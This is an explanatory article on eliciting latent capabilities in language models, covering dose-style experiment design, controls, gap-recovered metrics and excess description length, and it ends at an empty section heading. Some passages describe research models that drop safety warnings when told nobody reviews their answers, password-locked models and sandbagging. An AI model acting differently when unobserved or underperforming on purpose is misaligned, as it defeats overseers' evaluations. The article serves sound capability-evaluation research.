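# Trigger-exposure experiments: how much training or prompting brings out a language model's latent capabilities

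## What is a trigger-exposure experiment, and what is a latent capability?

In a trigger-exposure experiment, researchers take a language model that does badly at a task, give it a small, known amount of prompting or further training, and measure how much it improves. Sometimes it improves far more than it could have learned to from so little material. The usual explanation is that the model had already acquired the capability in its original training but was not showing it. Researchers call such a capability latent.

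*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. Du and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers in a network that training adjusts), on 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of two American mathematics competitions. The model solved 5.38% of the problems with 20 worked solutions in its prompt, and 17.10% after further training on the same 20 solutions. A specialised mathematics model more than twice its size solved 11.72%.

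The 20 solutions came from a "reasoning" model, which writes out long stretches of trial and checking before it answers. Du and colleagues argue that 20 solutions are unlikely to convey much new factual knowledge, so the training must have changed how the model approached problems.

That seems broadly right, though the model still failed about five problems in six at 17%, and the researchers' other trials complicate the explanation. Training on thousands of solutions from an ordinary, non-reasoning model raised the score to between 11% and 12%, so plainer material can produce much of the gain from 5% to 17% if there is enough of it. Training on fifty solutions by experienced human competitors left the score between 3.9% and 5.5%. If the researchers had tried only those, they would have seen no sign of a latent capability. Smaller versions of the model, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, did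 no better than the specialised mathematics model after the same training. We would expect this if a few solutions only work on a model that already has most of the skill, but larger models may also learn faster from any training data.

"Trigger-exposure" is a descriptive label for these experiments. The researchers who run them mostly speak of eliciting capabilities, or of the sample efficiency of fine-tuning, meaning how few examples it needs. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) uses the phrase "ability elicitation". The exposure is the amount of prompting or training that the model receives, which researchers can count in examples, in tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) or in passes through the examples. Du and colleagues used 20 examples, or roughly 70,000 tokens, and ran through the whole set 50 times.

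The unit used to count training data can make a result look more impressive. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, report large gains from training on "one problem". The training data for that problem included 600 different critiques of attempted solutions, written by stronger models. This is still very little training material, but much more than one example.

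### How a model comes by its capabilities

Most of what a language model can do comes from pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. The result is a base model, such as Qwen2.5-32B.

Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user writes a request, either alone (zero-shot prompting) or after some solved examples (few-shot prompting). Anything the model learns from the examples lasts only while they remain in its input.

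In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect inputs paired with the answers they want and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more likely. The method doesn't limit how much training they do. Wang and colleagues note that the makers of one reasoning model, Phi-4-Reasoning, fine-tuned it on 16 billion tokens from over a million examples. So knowing that a model was fine-tuned isn't enough to tell whether it learned something new.

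In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training therefore can't reinforce a good answer that the model never produces.

During training, developers can save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Wang and colleagues saved one every ten training steps, then kept whichever did best on 500 separate problems. In trigger-exposure experiments, researchers can also test each checkpoint to see how performance changed as the exposure grew.

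### A measured dose and a secret phrase

The word "trigger" has a different meaning in computer security. A backdoor trigger is a phrase or other signal that someone has planted in a model's training to set off a particular behaviour. The model acts normally until the trigger appears.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to warn users about obvious dangers in their plans, but to leave the warnings out when the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) indicated that nobody would review the answers. That line in the system prompt is a trigger in the security sense. They trained four more models in the same way, each with a different bad habit behind the same trigger, and built a control model without the habit for each of the five. Ten prompt-based attacks failed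 to distinguish the models with a hidden habit from their controls.

They then fine-tuned each pair without the trigger, using 450 blatant examples of the bad habit that never mentioned missing review, and let only 5% of the parameters change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden habit took it up more strongly than its control. The exposure here is the 450 examples and the 5% of parameters, and an auditor can set both without knowing what the trigger phrase is or whether there is one.

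Strictly speaking, this experiment concerns a tendency rather than a capability. Any competent model can leave out a warning, and Kane and colleagues tested how inclined each model was to do so. A capability experiment tests whether a model can do something at all. In both cases, the researcher infers what was there beforehand from how little it takes to bring it out, but the conclusions are not interchangeable.

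Researchers have also built triggers that bring out good performance. "Password-locked" models answer well only when the prompt contains a password. Linguists use "trigger" in another sense, for input that leads a child to settle on one of several grammars already available to the child.

### Exhibited, possessed, hidden, latent

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful set of definitions. The definitions are informal because the researchers knew of no rigorous ones.

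A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs that represent the task. Whether it does so depends heavily on the prompt. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, although the models could give better answers and did so for other users.

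A model *possesses* a capability if it exhibits that capability under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not effectively supply the capability. Suppose the task is to translate single words from French to English. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, so if the model then translates well, it already had the capability. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not reasonable, because a model with no French could look the words up.

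A capability is *hidden* from someone if there is a prompt that brings it out and that person does not know the prompt. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an outside auditor but known to a user who found the right wording. This also makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since an untried prompt might still bring it out.

These definitions deliberately cover only capabilities that prompting can bring out. If no reasonable prompt works but a little fine-tuning does, the model does not "possess" the capability in this sense, and Greenblatt and colleagues explicitly leave such cases out. This scope is too narrow for trigger-exposure experiments, because it would exclude much of what they find. For example, Qwen2.5-32B did poorly with 20 solutions in its prompt and much better after training on them. A latent capability is therefore better defined as one that a model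 has acquired in training but does not show under ordinary prompting, whether a cleverer prompt or a little fine-tuning brings it out.

The wider definition brings back the dictionary problem and makes it harder to spot, because anyone can see a dictionary in a prompt, whereas what a model learns from fine-tuning is stored in its parameters. A model fine-tuned on fifty thousand French–English word pairs will translate, but it may well have learned its French from those pairs. If a model fine-tuned on only ten pairs translates thousands of other words, the ten pairs cannot have supplied the vocabulary. We therefore use the size of the exposure to judge whether the capability was latent, as we used the word "reasonable" for prompts. Size is a matter of degree, and there is no obvious point between ten pairs and fifty thousand at which the judgment changes.

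*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) describes models that held a map of a grid largely without using it. The researchers placed one fruit at each position on the grid, then moved around it at random and listed each fruit they passed. The model saw only the list. It then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one, with a few solved pairs to show what "right" meant. Models did poorly with only this help. Yet the researchers could recover which fruits were neighbours from the models' internal activity, using a probe, a simple statistical reader trained for the purpose.

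Next they put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own arrangement of fruits. Accuracy rose on every grid they tried. The probe read the map no better than before, so the demonstrations had not improved the map. Instead, the models used it more, since erasing it from their activity damaged the answers more with demonstrations than without. The models built this map from the list in the prompt, whereas a latent capability in the usual sense comes from training. Still, the experiment shows directly that a model can contain the needed information, fail the test, and then pass it after a few examples that add nothing to that information.

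### Eliciting and teaching

Elicitation means bringing out a capability that the model already has, while teaching means training the model to have a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out why people confuse the two in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Before any exposure, a model with a latent capability and a model without it can get exactly the same score. Afterwards both may improve, and keep improving with more data, so we can't tell from a rising score alone whether the capability was elicited or taught.

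In their account, elicitation can take very few examples because the examples only have to pick out an ability the model already has. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2", depending on how it interprets the task. If it can produce all three, one example is enough to show which kind of reply the user wants. The same example does little for a model that cannot add, because knowing that the user wants a sum does not help it calculate one. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a theoretical analysis of prompting, in which demonstrations let a model retrieve tasks it met in pretraining, or close relatives and combinations of them, and more demonstrations make the retrieval more reliable.

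Donoway and colleagues measure the difference by how many bits of information a model absorbs from its examples. In practice, a single training run can do some of both.

### Why the amount matters

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, before they decide whether and how to release them. Ordinary tests put questions to the model and score the replies, so they measure only the capabilities it exhibits. If one more example would have brought out a dangerous capability, the test has missed it, and the report will look the same as one on a harmless model. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) write in *The Elicitation Game* that people have elicited latent capabilities from models in numerous cases, sometimes long after the initial release.

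Who can bring out a latent capability depends on the kind and amount of exposure it takes. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* names prompting and fine-tuning on the particular task as two common ways for a developer to elicit a capability in testing. Outsiders can use the same methods. If a prompt is enough, anyone with an account can bring out the capability. If it takes a little fine-tuning, only people with a copy of the model's parameters or access to a fine-tuning service can do so. When the parameters are published, that includes anyone with suitable hardware.

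Bringing out a latent capability need not take much computing power. Wang and colleagues used five hours of GPU time to train a 7-billion-parameter model on their one problem and its 600 critiques, which raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 27.3% to 42.2%. They also report a more careful measurement of the starting score, 32.2%, so the real gain is probably nearer ten points than fifteen. *Bits That Count* reports that in many cases a few bits of information from a single example unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance, while teaching a model a new capability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. Donoway and colleagues describe the need to obtain all that information as a higher and more predictable barrier.

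## How is such an experiment designed?

The basic design resembles a dose-response study in medicine. Researchers give copies of one model increasing amounts of exposure, run the same test on every copy, and plot the scores against the amounts. The resulting graph is called an exposure curve. The harder part is making sure that the curve reflects what the model could already do, rather than a badly worded prompt, a lucky choice of examples, or a test whose answers the model has seen before.

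Published guidance on elicitation covers many of the steps. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote for its own researchers. The researchers are expected to establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the training data, and report negative as well as positive results. The research organisation METR (2024) proposed an example protocol for testing the risks from autonomous systems, and suggested that its elicitation guidelines could also help with other capability tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more recent advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union.

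This guidance is mainly about measuring a model's capabilities accurately, so evaluators may try as many prompts and settings as their resources allow. In a trigger-exposure experiment, they also have to count their attempts. An evaluator who tries two hundred prompts and reports only the best one may have measured the capability well, but the report badly understates the effort it took to find that prompt.

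### A narrow capability and fresh items

Researchers first define the capability narrowly enough that a model could clearly fail the test. For example, "adding two three-digit numbers and giving only the sum" is narrow enough, but "arithmetic" is too broad. It also helps to decide what would count as supplying the capability rather than bringing it out. NAAIMES recommends a precise definition before testing starts, and describes preregistration, in which researchers document and approve their experiments in advance, as best practice. Preregistration is particularly useful here because a researcher who can choose the ceiling and the unit of exposure afterwards has many ways to make a result look more impressive.

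The researchers then divide up the test items. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using two to five items for a first look at the model's behaviour, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. It considers tuning on the final items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. An experiment that uses training also needs a separate pool of training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues, who had to create a hidden capability before eliciting it, used 10% of their problems to train a weak model, 40% to train the password-locked model to imitate it, 30% for elicitation and 20% for testing.

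The final items should also be new to the model. If the questions and answers were in its pretraining text, it may have memorised some of them, and a few training examples could make it recite them. The score would then rise quickly, just as it would for a real latent capability. Leaked items are therefore a more serious problem here than in an ordinary test, where they only inflate the score. Researchers can keep the items private, write them after the model's training cutoff, or change the numbers in old problems and see whether the score drops.

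### The starting score and the ceiling

A model's starting score depends on how the researchers format the prompt. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which subtle changes to the formatting of few-shot prompts moved the accuracy of several open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites a post by the AI developer Anthropic that reported changes of about 5 points from details such as writing (1) instead of (A). Those models were older, and newer ones may be less sensitive. But if such a small change can move a score by 5 points, a gain of 5 points after one training example is weak evidence of a latent capability.

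It makes sense to measure the model's initial performance under several reasonable prompts and report the full range of scores. The average shows how well the model does with ordinary prompting. The best prompt, which researchers should choose using the tuning items, gives a stricter baseline, since any gain beyond it can't come from fixing a poorly worded prompt.

Some failures have nothing to do with the capability, for example when a bug cuts off half the instructions. Evaluators call these spurious and try to fix them before scoring. But METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators may overestimate a model if they wrongly treat some failures as spurious.

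The ceiling is the score that represents full elicitation, and researchers set it in several ways. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses the score after full fine-tuning, which lets every parameter change. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used the higher of human performance and the model's best score after training on up to 5,000 examples. With a password-locked model, researchers can enter the password and measure the model's score.

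Human performance can be a poor guide to what a particular model can reach. On two large question sets, MMLU (57 subjects) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), Je and Raffel found that model performance stayed below about 75% of the human level even after 10,000 examples. If the human level is too high a ceiling for the model, measuring against it makes every exposure look less effective than it was.

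Full fine-tuning has a different problem, because it may teach the model new skills. Suppose a model starts at 20%, could already manage 62% with the right trigger, and reaches 80% after long training. Perfect elicitation would then close only 42 of the 60 points, or 70% of the gap, and the researchers would seem to have failed to bring out the other 18 points, which the model actually learned in training.

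### Choosing the exposures

Researchers should vary one unit of exposure, such as examples or trained parameters, and report the others, because one unit can't be reliably converted into another. Ten long mathematical solutions can contain more tokens than a hundred multiple-choice answers. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* varied the number of trained parameters and found that training 10 to 100 could recover up to half of the performance gap. This result shows how few parameters need to change, but not how many examples are needed to train them.

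A typical series of exposures starts with 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 examples. Multiplying by four each time covers a wide range in a few runs and puts most of the measurements at the low end, where a latent capability should appear. Je and Raffel trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks with 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples. Scores varied most at the smaller sizes and tended to level off before 2,500 to 5,000. On some tasks the score jumped at 50 examples, the smallest amount they tried. Their series suited their purpose of helping people decide how much data to label, but it cannot show whether one example would have been enough.

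Each training run should start from a fresh copy of the original model so that exposures don't add up across runs. Researchers sometimes save time by testing checkpoints from a single run, but that measures something different, because a model that has made fifty passes through the same four examples has had many more updates without seeing any new examples.

### Repeating the runs

When a model is trained on only a few examples, chance can strongly affect the result. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports full fine-tuning on 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations, with five runs for each number ("sandbagged" means that the model performs below its real ability). In one setting, the average score was 79.35, plus or minus almost 25 points, with eight demonstrations, and 91.80, plus or minus about one point, with sixteen. A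 single run with eight demonstrations could therefore have been very misleading.

Part of this variation comes from which examples the researchers happen to draw, the order of those examples, and the random numbers that the training software uses, which researchers control with a "seed". A good design repeats every exposure with several draws and several seeds. Greenblatt and colleagues base their error bars on three seeds, which is better than one but gives only a rough idea of the spread.

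It is also better to plot every run than to report only the average, which can hide how the runs differ. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that models trained with different seeds can fall into two groups, one that does well on a task and one that does badly. If three runs score 90% and two score 10%, the average is 58%, although no run scored close to that.

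These two groups arise during the models' original training, so repeating the fine-tuning won't reveal them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained models of five sizes (14 to 410 million parameters), with ten random starts for each size, and confirms that luck also affects whether and when a capability appears. These models are tiny by current standards, but if researchers find a capability in one 7-billion-parameter model, another of the same size and recipe might still lack it.

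The model's answers can also vary between attempts. NAAIMES notes that this happens even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, and recommends several attempts at each item.

### Gap recovered, with an invented example

Raw scores are hard to compare between tasks, so researchers convert them into the share of the gap that an exposure closes:

gap recovered = (score after exposure − starting score) ÷ (ceiling − starting score)

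A value of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means the model has reached the ceiling. In an invented example, a model starts at 20% and its ceiling is 80%, so the gap is 60 points. After one training example it scores 44%, a gain of 24 points, or 40% of the gap. A control model that lacks the capability also starts at 20% and trains on the same examples. The table puts both models on the same scale, from 20% to 80%.

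| Examples | Tested model: score | Tested model: gap recovered | Control model: score | Control model: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 40% | 21% | 2% |
| 4 | 65% | 75% | 23% | 5% |
| 16 | 74% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| 64 | 77% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

Two useful numbers to report are how many examples a model needs to recover half of the gap and how many it needs to recover 95%. The tested model recovers half with between one and four examples and 95% with 64. The control model needs 64 examples to recover half, at least 16 times as many as the tested model.

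The best evidence in this table for a latent capability is the result at four examples, where the tested model scores 65% and the control 23%. At 64 examples the tested model scores 77%, but it may have learned some of that ability from the training data, since the control has learned a good deal from the same data. Testing only at 64 examples would therefore have given much weaker evidence of a latent capability.

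Some of the variation in these scores is due to chance. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% on 200 items this is about 3.5 percentage points, so the control's score of 50% could easily have been 46% or 54% with different items. The 42-point difference at four examples is far too large to be chance, but the difference between the tested model's last two scores, 74% and 77%, could be.

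This makes the 95% mark much less reliable than the halfway mark. At a score of 77%, the standard error is 3 points, or 5% of the gap, so the true share of the gap closed could well be 90% or 100%. Reducing the error to one point would take nearly 1,800 items. If the ceiling were only 10 points above the start, a 3-point error would be 30% of the gap. These error estimates exclude variation between training runs and error in the starting score and the ceiling.

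The formula can also mislead when a few extreme answers dominate the average. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports an attempt to make a model give shorter answers. Fine-tuning closed −16.5% of the gap in mean answer length, which would mean it made the model worse, but it closed 86.9% of the gap in median length. The fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself, producing very long answers that pulled up the mean. Scores between 0% and 100% are less sensitive to extreme answers, but the gap recovered will still be negative if training damages the model.

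Other summaries use the whole curve. Je and Raffel scale the scores from 0 to 1 in the same way and take the average height of the curve, so a task that a model picks up after a few examples gets a value near 1. They also assume that more data never hurts, so if a score falls at a larger exposure, they replace it with the best earlier one. This is reasonable for someone who wants the best model within a budget, but a researcher studying exposure would want to see the drop.

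### What the controls rule out

The control model in the invented example tests whether the examples alone could have produced the improvement. Researchers can use a network without pretraining, an earlier checkpoint of the tested model, a smaller model, or a model whose pretraining text left out the relevant material. A network without pretraining is the weakest comparison because it can't read the questions.

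Smaller models are easy to get and can be informative, as *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* shows. Training on 29 worked solutions from a reasoning model greatly improved the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of such solutions, so the solutions were not enough by themselves. But size may explain part of the difference, as with the smaller models that Du and colleagues tried. Using an earlier checkpoint of the same model avoids this problem.

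To test whether the correct answers matter, researchers also train the model on random labels. They keep the questions and the amount of training the same but shuffle the answers between questions. If the score rises as much as it does with correct answers, the model did not need the link between questions and answers, and may only have learned what sort of reply the test expects. When Donoway and colleagues apply their measure of absorbed information to random labels, the result is close to zero. With multiple-choice questions, researchers have to check the shuffled answers, because on average a quarter of random answers to four-option questions will be right.

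A more direct way to test for format learning is to use examples that show the right format but don't require the capability. Suppose the test accepts only "579" and the model answers "The sum is 579". It will score zero even though it can add, and one example may fix this. Donoway and colleagues describe format learning as a brief early effect, separate from acquiring a capability. Researchers could train a copy of the model to reply with a bare number by asking it to repeat numbers, then use the copy's score on the addition test as the new starting point. In the invented example, if this training alone raised the score from 20% to 35%, the first addition example would recover 9 of the remaining 45 points, or 20% of the gap instead of 40%.

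Training the model on an unrelated task tests whether any training would have worked. If training on news summaries makes a model better at addition, the summaries can't have taught it to add, so the ability was probably already there and the model was, for example, refusing or not trying. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one task could unlock capabilities on other tasks, even when they had locked those capabilities with different passwords. Improvement after unrelated training is therefore evidence of a latent capability and a general trigger. If only relevant examples help, they may have either elicited the ability or taught it.

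It also helps to test on a kind of problem that the examples leave out. A researcher could train a model on additions that don't involve carrying and test it on additions that do. A few such examples seem unlikely to teach a model to carry. Greenblatt and colleagues ran tests like this on their password-locked models and found that training on one easily recognisable group of problems could unlock good performance on the others. For a claim about a latent capability, I would give this control more weight than any other except the comparison with an earlier checkpoint.

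### Settings that change the result

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, can decide whether a small exposure works. Four examples barely change the model if the rate is too low. Donoway and colleagues note that training with too high a rate can become unstable and make the model worse on new items, and that training for too long can do the same. Yet Greenblatt and colleagues found that many passes through a few examples worked best in their experiments. No single setting suits every exposure, so researchers have to tune the learning rate and the number of passes for each one. They should tune the control model just as carefully, since it might otherwise do badly only because its settings were wrong.

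A researcher who trains on four examples but tunes the settings on 500 labelled problems has used far more information than four examples provide. The result may still show that four examples can bring out the capability, but someone with only four examples might not be able to do it. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators record every setting they try, including those they discard, which would let readers judge this.

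Poor demonstrations can limit the score, no matter how many are used. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their ceiling. On one task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because they were hard for the model to imitate. Training the locked model on answers from the strong model it had learned to copy brought it very close to the ceiling. If an exposure curve levels off early, the demonstrations may be the cause.

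Researchers should also allow the same amount of computing power during the test at every level of exposure. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing power AI agents may use changes their measured capability. The limit also needs to be high, because a model that has just learned to write long solutions may otherwise hit it before reaching an answer.

### Estimating the exposure in advance

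Running the full series for every task takes a lot of compute, and the starting score is little help in choosing which tasks to test. Je and Raffel found that tasks with similar starting scores could need very different amounts of data.

One method uses 32 labelled examples to estimate how much fine-tuning data a model will need, without fine-tuning it first. For each example, it calculates the gradient, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the correct answer more likely. It then compares the gradients in pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. If most pairs point in similar directions, training on one example also helps with the others, so a few examples should be enough. The method works best with examples on which the model is least confident, so the 32 are taken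 from the least confident 10%.

A linear formula fitted on other tasks predicts the exposure curve's average height, A, from the median similarity. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, A is about 0.31 + 0.545 × similarity. The predicted curve is xᵖ, where x runs from 0 to 1 along a logarithmic scale of examples and p = (1 − A)/A, which makes the curve's average height equal A. At a similarity of 0.21, the average over the study's 30 tasks, A is 0.42 and the curve reaches half its maximum height about 60% of the way along, or at roughly 170 examples on a scale from 1 to 5,000.

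Across the 30 tasks, the predicted heights were off by 0.086 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simpler measures, such as the model's confidence, were off by 0.12 to 0.13. People who followed the prediction to reach 90% of the target performance would label about 700 more examples than they needed, compared with 2,600 more if they labelled all 5,000 from the start. The formula must be refitted for each model family, and the method does worse on tasks like MMLU, where the model never gets near the assumed ceiling.

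For a trigger-exposure experiment, such an estimate is most useful for choosing which exposures to try. It is little help in judging whether one example or ten would be enough, because the curves it is based on have no measurements between 0 and 50 examples. It also doesn't explain why a task needs few examples. The gradients might point in similar directions because the model already has the skill, or because the task follows a simple rule that the model can learn quickly.

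## How can revealing a capability be told apart from teaching it?

Test scores alone can't show whether training revealed a capability or taught it, because a model with the latent capability and a model without it can have the same scores before and after training. Accuracy also misses progress that doesn't change the model's answer. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 40%, but a wrong answer still has 45%, a model that always gives its most likely answer gets the same score as before.

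Researchers have tried to measure how much information the training had to supply. Donoway and colleagues count the bits that a model absorbs from its examples, which they call excess description length (EDL). Another measure, task complexity, is the length of the shortest program that gets a pretrained model to do the task. If a model needs little information by either measure to reach a high score, this suggests that it already had most of what it needed.

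### Predictions as codes

A language model gives each possible answer to a question a probability. Its loss on that question is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is 3 bits if p is 1/8, 1 bit if p is 1/2, and 0.2 bits if p is 87%.

The loss is also the length of a message that gives the correct answer. Two people who share a model can agree to use shorter codes for answers to which it assigns higher probability. Sending the correct answer then takes −log₂ p bits on average, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer.

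Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with a story about two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has trained a model on a set of questions and answers. Bob has the same starting model and the same questions, but no answers. Alice wants Bob to end up with her trained model, but sending its parameters could take billions of bits, so she sends the answers instead. She encodes the first answer using the starting model's predictions. After she sends it, they both train on that answer in exactly the same way, which keeps their models identical. She encodes the second answer using the updated model, and so on. Her messages get shorter as the models improve. Once Bob has all the answers, he can repeat any further passes Alice made through the data without needing anything else from her.

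The total length of Alice's messages is the prequential description length ("prequential" is short for predictive sequential). The idea goes back to work by Rissanen and Dawid in the 1970s and 1980s. Because Alice codes each answer before the models train on it, a model that merely memorises answers after seeing them does not shorten her messages.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) showed experimentally that deep networks can compress their training data even when the bits needed to describe their parameters are counted. Describing the training of a huge network in a few bits is therefore less odd than it may seem.

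### From message length to EDL

Some of what Alice sends is not worth learning. If a sentence has several equally good translations, even a perfect translator can't predict which one the dataset contains, so every such example will cost some bits. EDL therefore subtracts what the finished model would still need:

EDL = (sum of the losses on each example before training on it) − n × (final test loss)

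Here n is the number of training examples, and the final test loss is the average loss on new examples after training. On a graph of the loss against the number of examples, EDL is the area between the curve and its final level.

Whitney and colleagues had proposed a measure similar to EDL in 2021, called surplus description length. It subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach, which is usually unknown. But researchers can calculate EDL from an ordinary training log and a test.

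Only the first pass through the data counts towards the sum, though later passes affect EDL by changing the final test loss. So when Du and colleagues trained on the same 20 solutions 50 times, Alice would have had to send those solutions only once.

### The arithmetic in two invented runs

In the first run, the model has a latent capability. It trains on eight examples, with losses of 3.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 bits on the first four and 0.2 bits on each of the last four. The losses add up to 4.9 bits. The final test loss is 0.2 bits, so the EDL is 4.9 − (8 × 0.2) = 3.3 bits.

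In the second run, the model has to learn the capability. Its loss falls by 0.1 bits with each example, from 3.0 to 0.3 over 28 examples, and these losses add up to 46.2 bits. The final test loss is again 0.2 bits per example, or 5.6 bits over 28 examples, so the EDL is 46.2 − 5.6 = 40.6 bits.

Both models finish with the same loss, but the second absorbs about twelve times as much information as the first. The table tracks both runs. It assumes that the test loss at each point equals the loss on the next training example, and that the first model's loss would have stayed at 0.2 if its training had continued.

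| Examples | Elicited: test loss | Elicited: EDL | Elicited: EDL per example | Taught: test loss | Taught: EDL | Taught: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.50 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.45 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.41 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.45 |
| 28 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 40.6 | 1.45 |

Elicitation can be told apart from teaching by comparing how much information each model needs to reach the same loss. A low EDL alone is not enough, because it can also mean that a model has hardly learned anything yet. After one example, the taught model has absorbed much less information than the elicited one. After eight examples, the two totals are almost equal, although the elicited model has finished learning and the taught model has barely started.

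The curves also differ in shape, with EDL per example falling from the start in the elicited run and rising in the taught one. Donoway and colleagues treat this difference as the main sign of which kind of learning is happening. In elicitation, the first example or two remove most of the model's uncertainty, so later ones add little. In teaching, early examples give the model parts of a skill that it can't yet use on new questions. Each further example helps more as the model combines those parts.

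### Toy models

Donoway and colleagues use simplified models of learning to work out how EDL should behave. The simplest has random labels. Suppose the answers to four-option questions are random, and the model starts by giving each option a probability of a quarter. Encoding each answer takes 2 bits, so 100 answers take 200 bits. Even if the model memorises all 100, its loss on new questions can't average below 2 bits, or 200 bits per 100 questions. At that minimum, the EDL is 200 − 200 = 0. If memorising makes the model confidently wrong on new questions, the EDL can be negative.

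This result depends on the model starting with sensible probabilities. If it initially favors full-sentence answers, encoding the first single-letter answer might take 10 bits. Training on random answers can then teach it to reply with A, B, C or D. That improves its predictions on new questions, so the EDL is positive even though the model has learned nothing about the subject.

In another toy model, one example is enough to pick out an ability the model already has and solve the whole task. Suppose a model is choosing between eight equally likely readings of a task, and each gives a different answer to the first question. The correct answer has a probability of one eighth, so its loss is 3 bits. Seeing that answer rules out seven of the eight readings. If the remaining reading gives a definite answer to every question, the test loss drops to zero and the EDL is 3 bits.

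With yes-or-no questions, this usually takes longer. If four readings predict yes and four predict no, the answer carries 1 bit of information and leaves four readings, so the model needs about three such examples. But if only one reading predicts yes and the answer is yes, that example carries 3 bits and leaves only that reading. Donoway and colleagues say a yes-or-no answer can add at most one bit to EDL. That is correct on average, but a single surprising answer can add more.

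The toy model doesn't explain where the short list of readings came from. The EDL would be the same whether the model had acquired all eight skills in pretraining or was quickly learning a simple rule.

Their third case concerns rules that apply to only some questions. If a rule saves 1 bit on 5% of the questions, it lowers the average loss by 0.05 bits. A dangerous skill that matters for one question in a hundred could therefore appear with hardly any change in EDL. Evaluators who care about that skill need a test made up of questions that require it.

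The paper models teaching as a "coupon collector's problem", in which someone collects random coupons until they have the full set. Suppose a task consists of 100 unrelated facts. Each question depends on one fact, chosen at random, and a model that doesn't know that fact has a loss 3 bits higher on the question. Seeing a fact once is enough to learn it, so the model eventually learns 100 × 3 = 300 bits.

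After ten examples the model knows about ten facts, but it still fails on most new questions, and the EDL is only about 0.15 bits per example. EDL per example peaks at about 0.9 bits after 179 examples, when the model has seen 83 of the 100 facts. By 1,000 examples it has fallen to 0.3 bits, because almost every example repeats a fact the model already knows. Under Donoway and colleagues' formula, the peak comes well before the model has seen all 100 facts, which takes about 520 examples on average, though they say it comes near full coverage.

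The last toy model shows how format learning affects EDL. If a model writes a full sentence where the test requires a number, its first few losses will be high and then drop sharply, and EDL per example may fall. EDL per example rises only later, when the model begins to learn the task itself. A researcher who stopped after eight examples might mistake the early fall for elicitation.

Besides teaching the format beforehand, researchers can avoid the mistake by counting the loss only on the words or digits that contain the answer.

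### Where EDL can mislead

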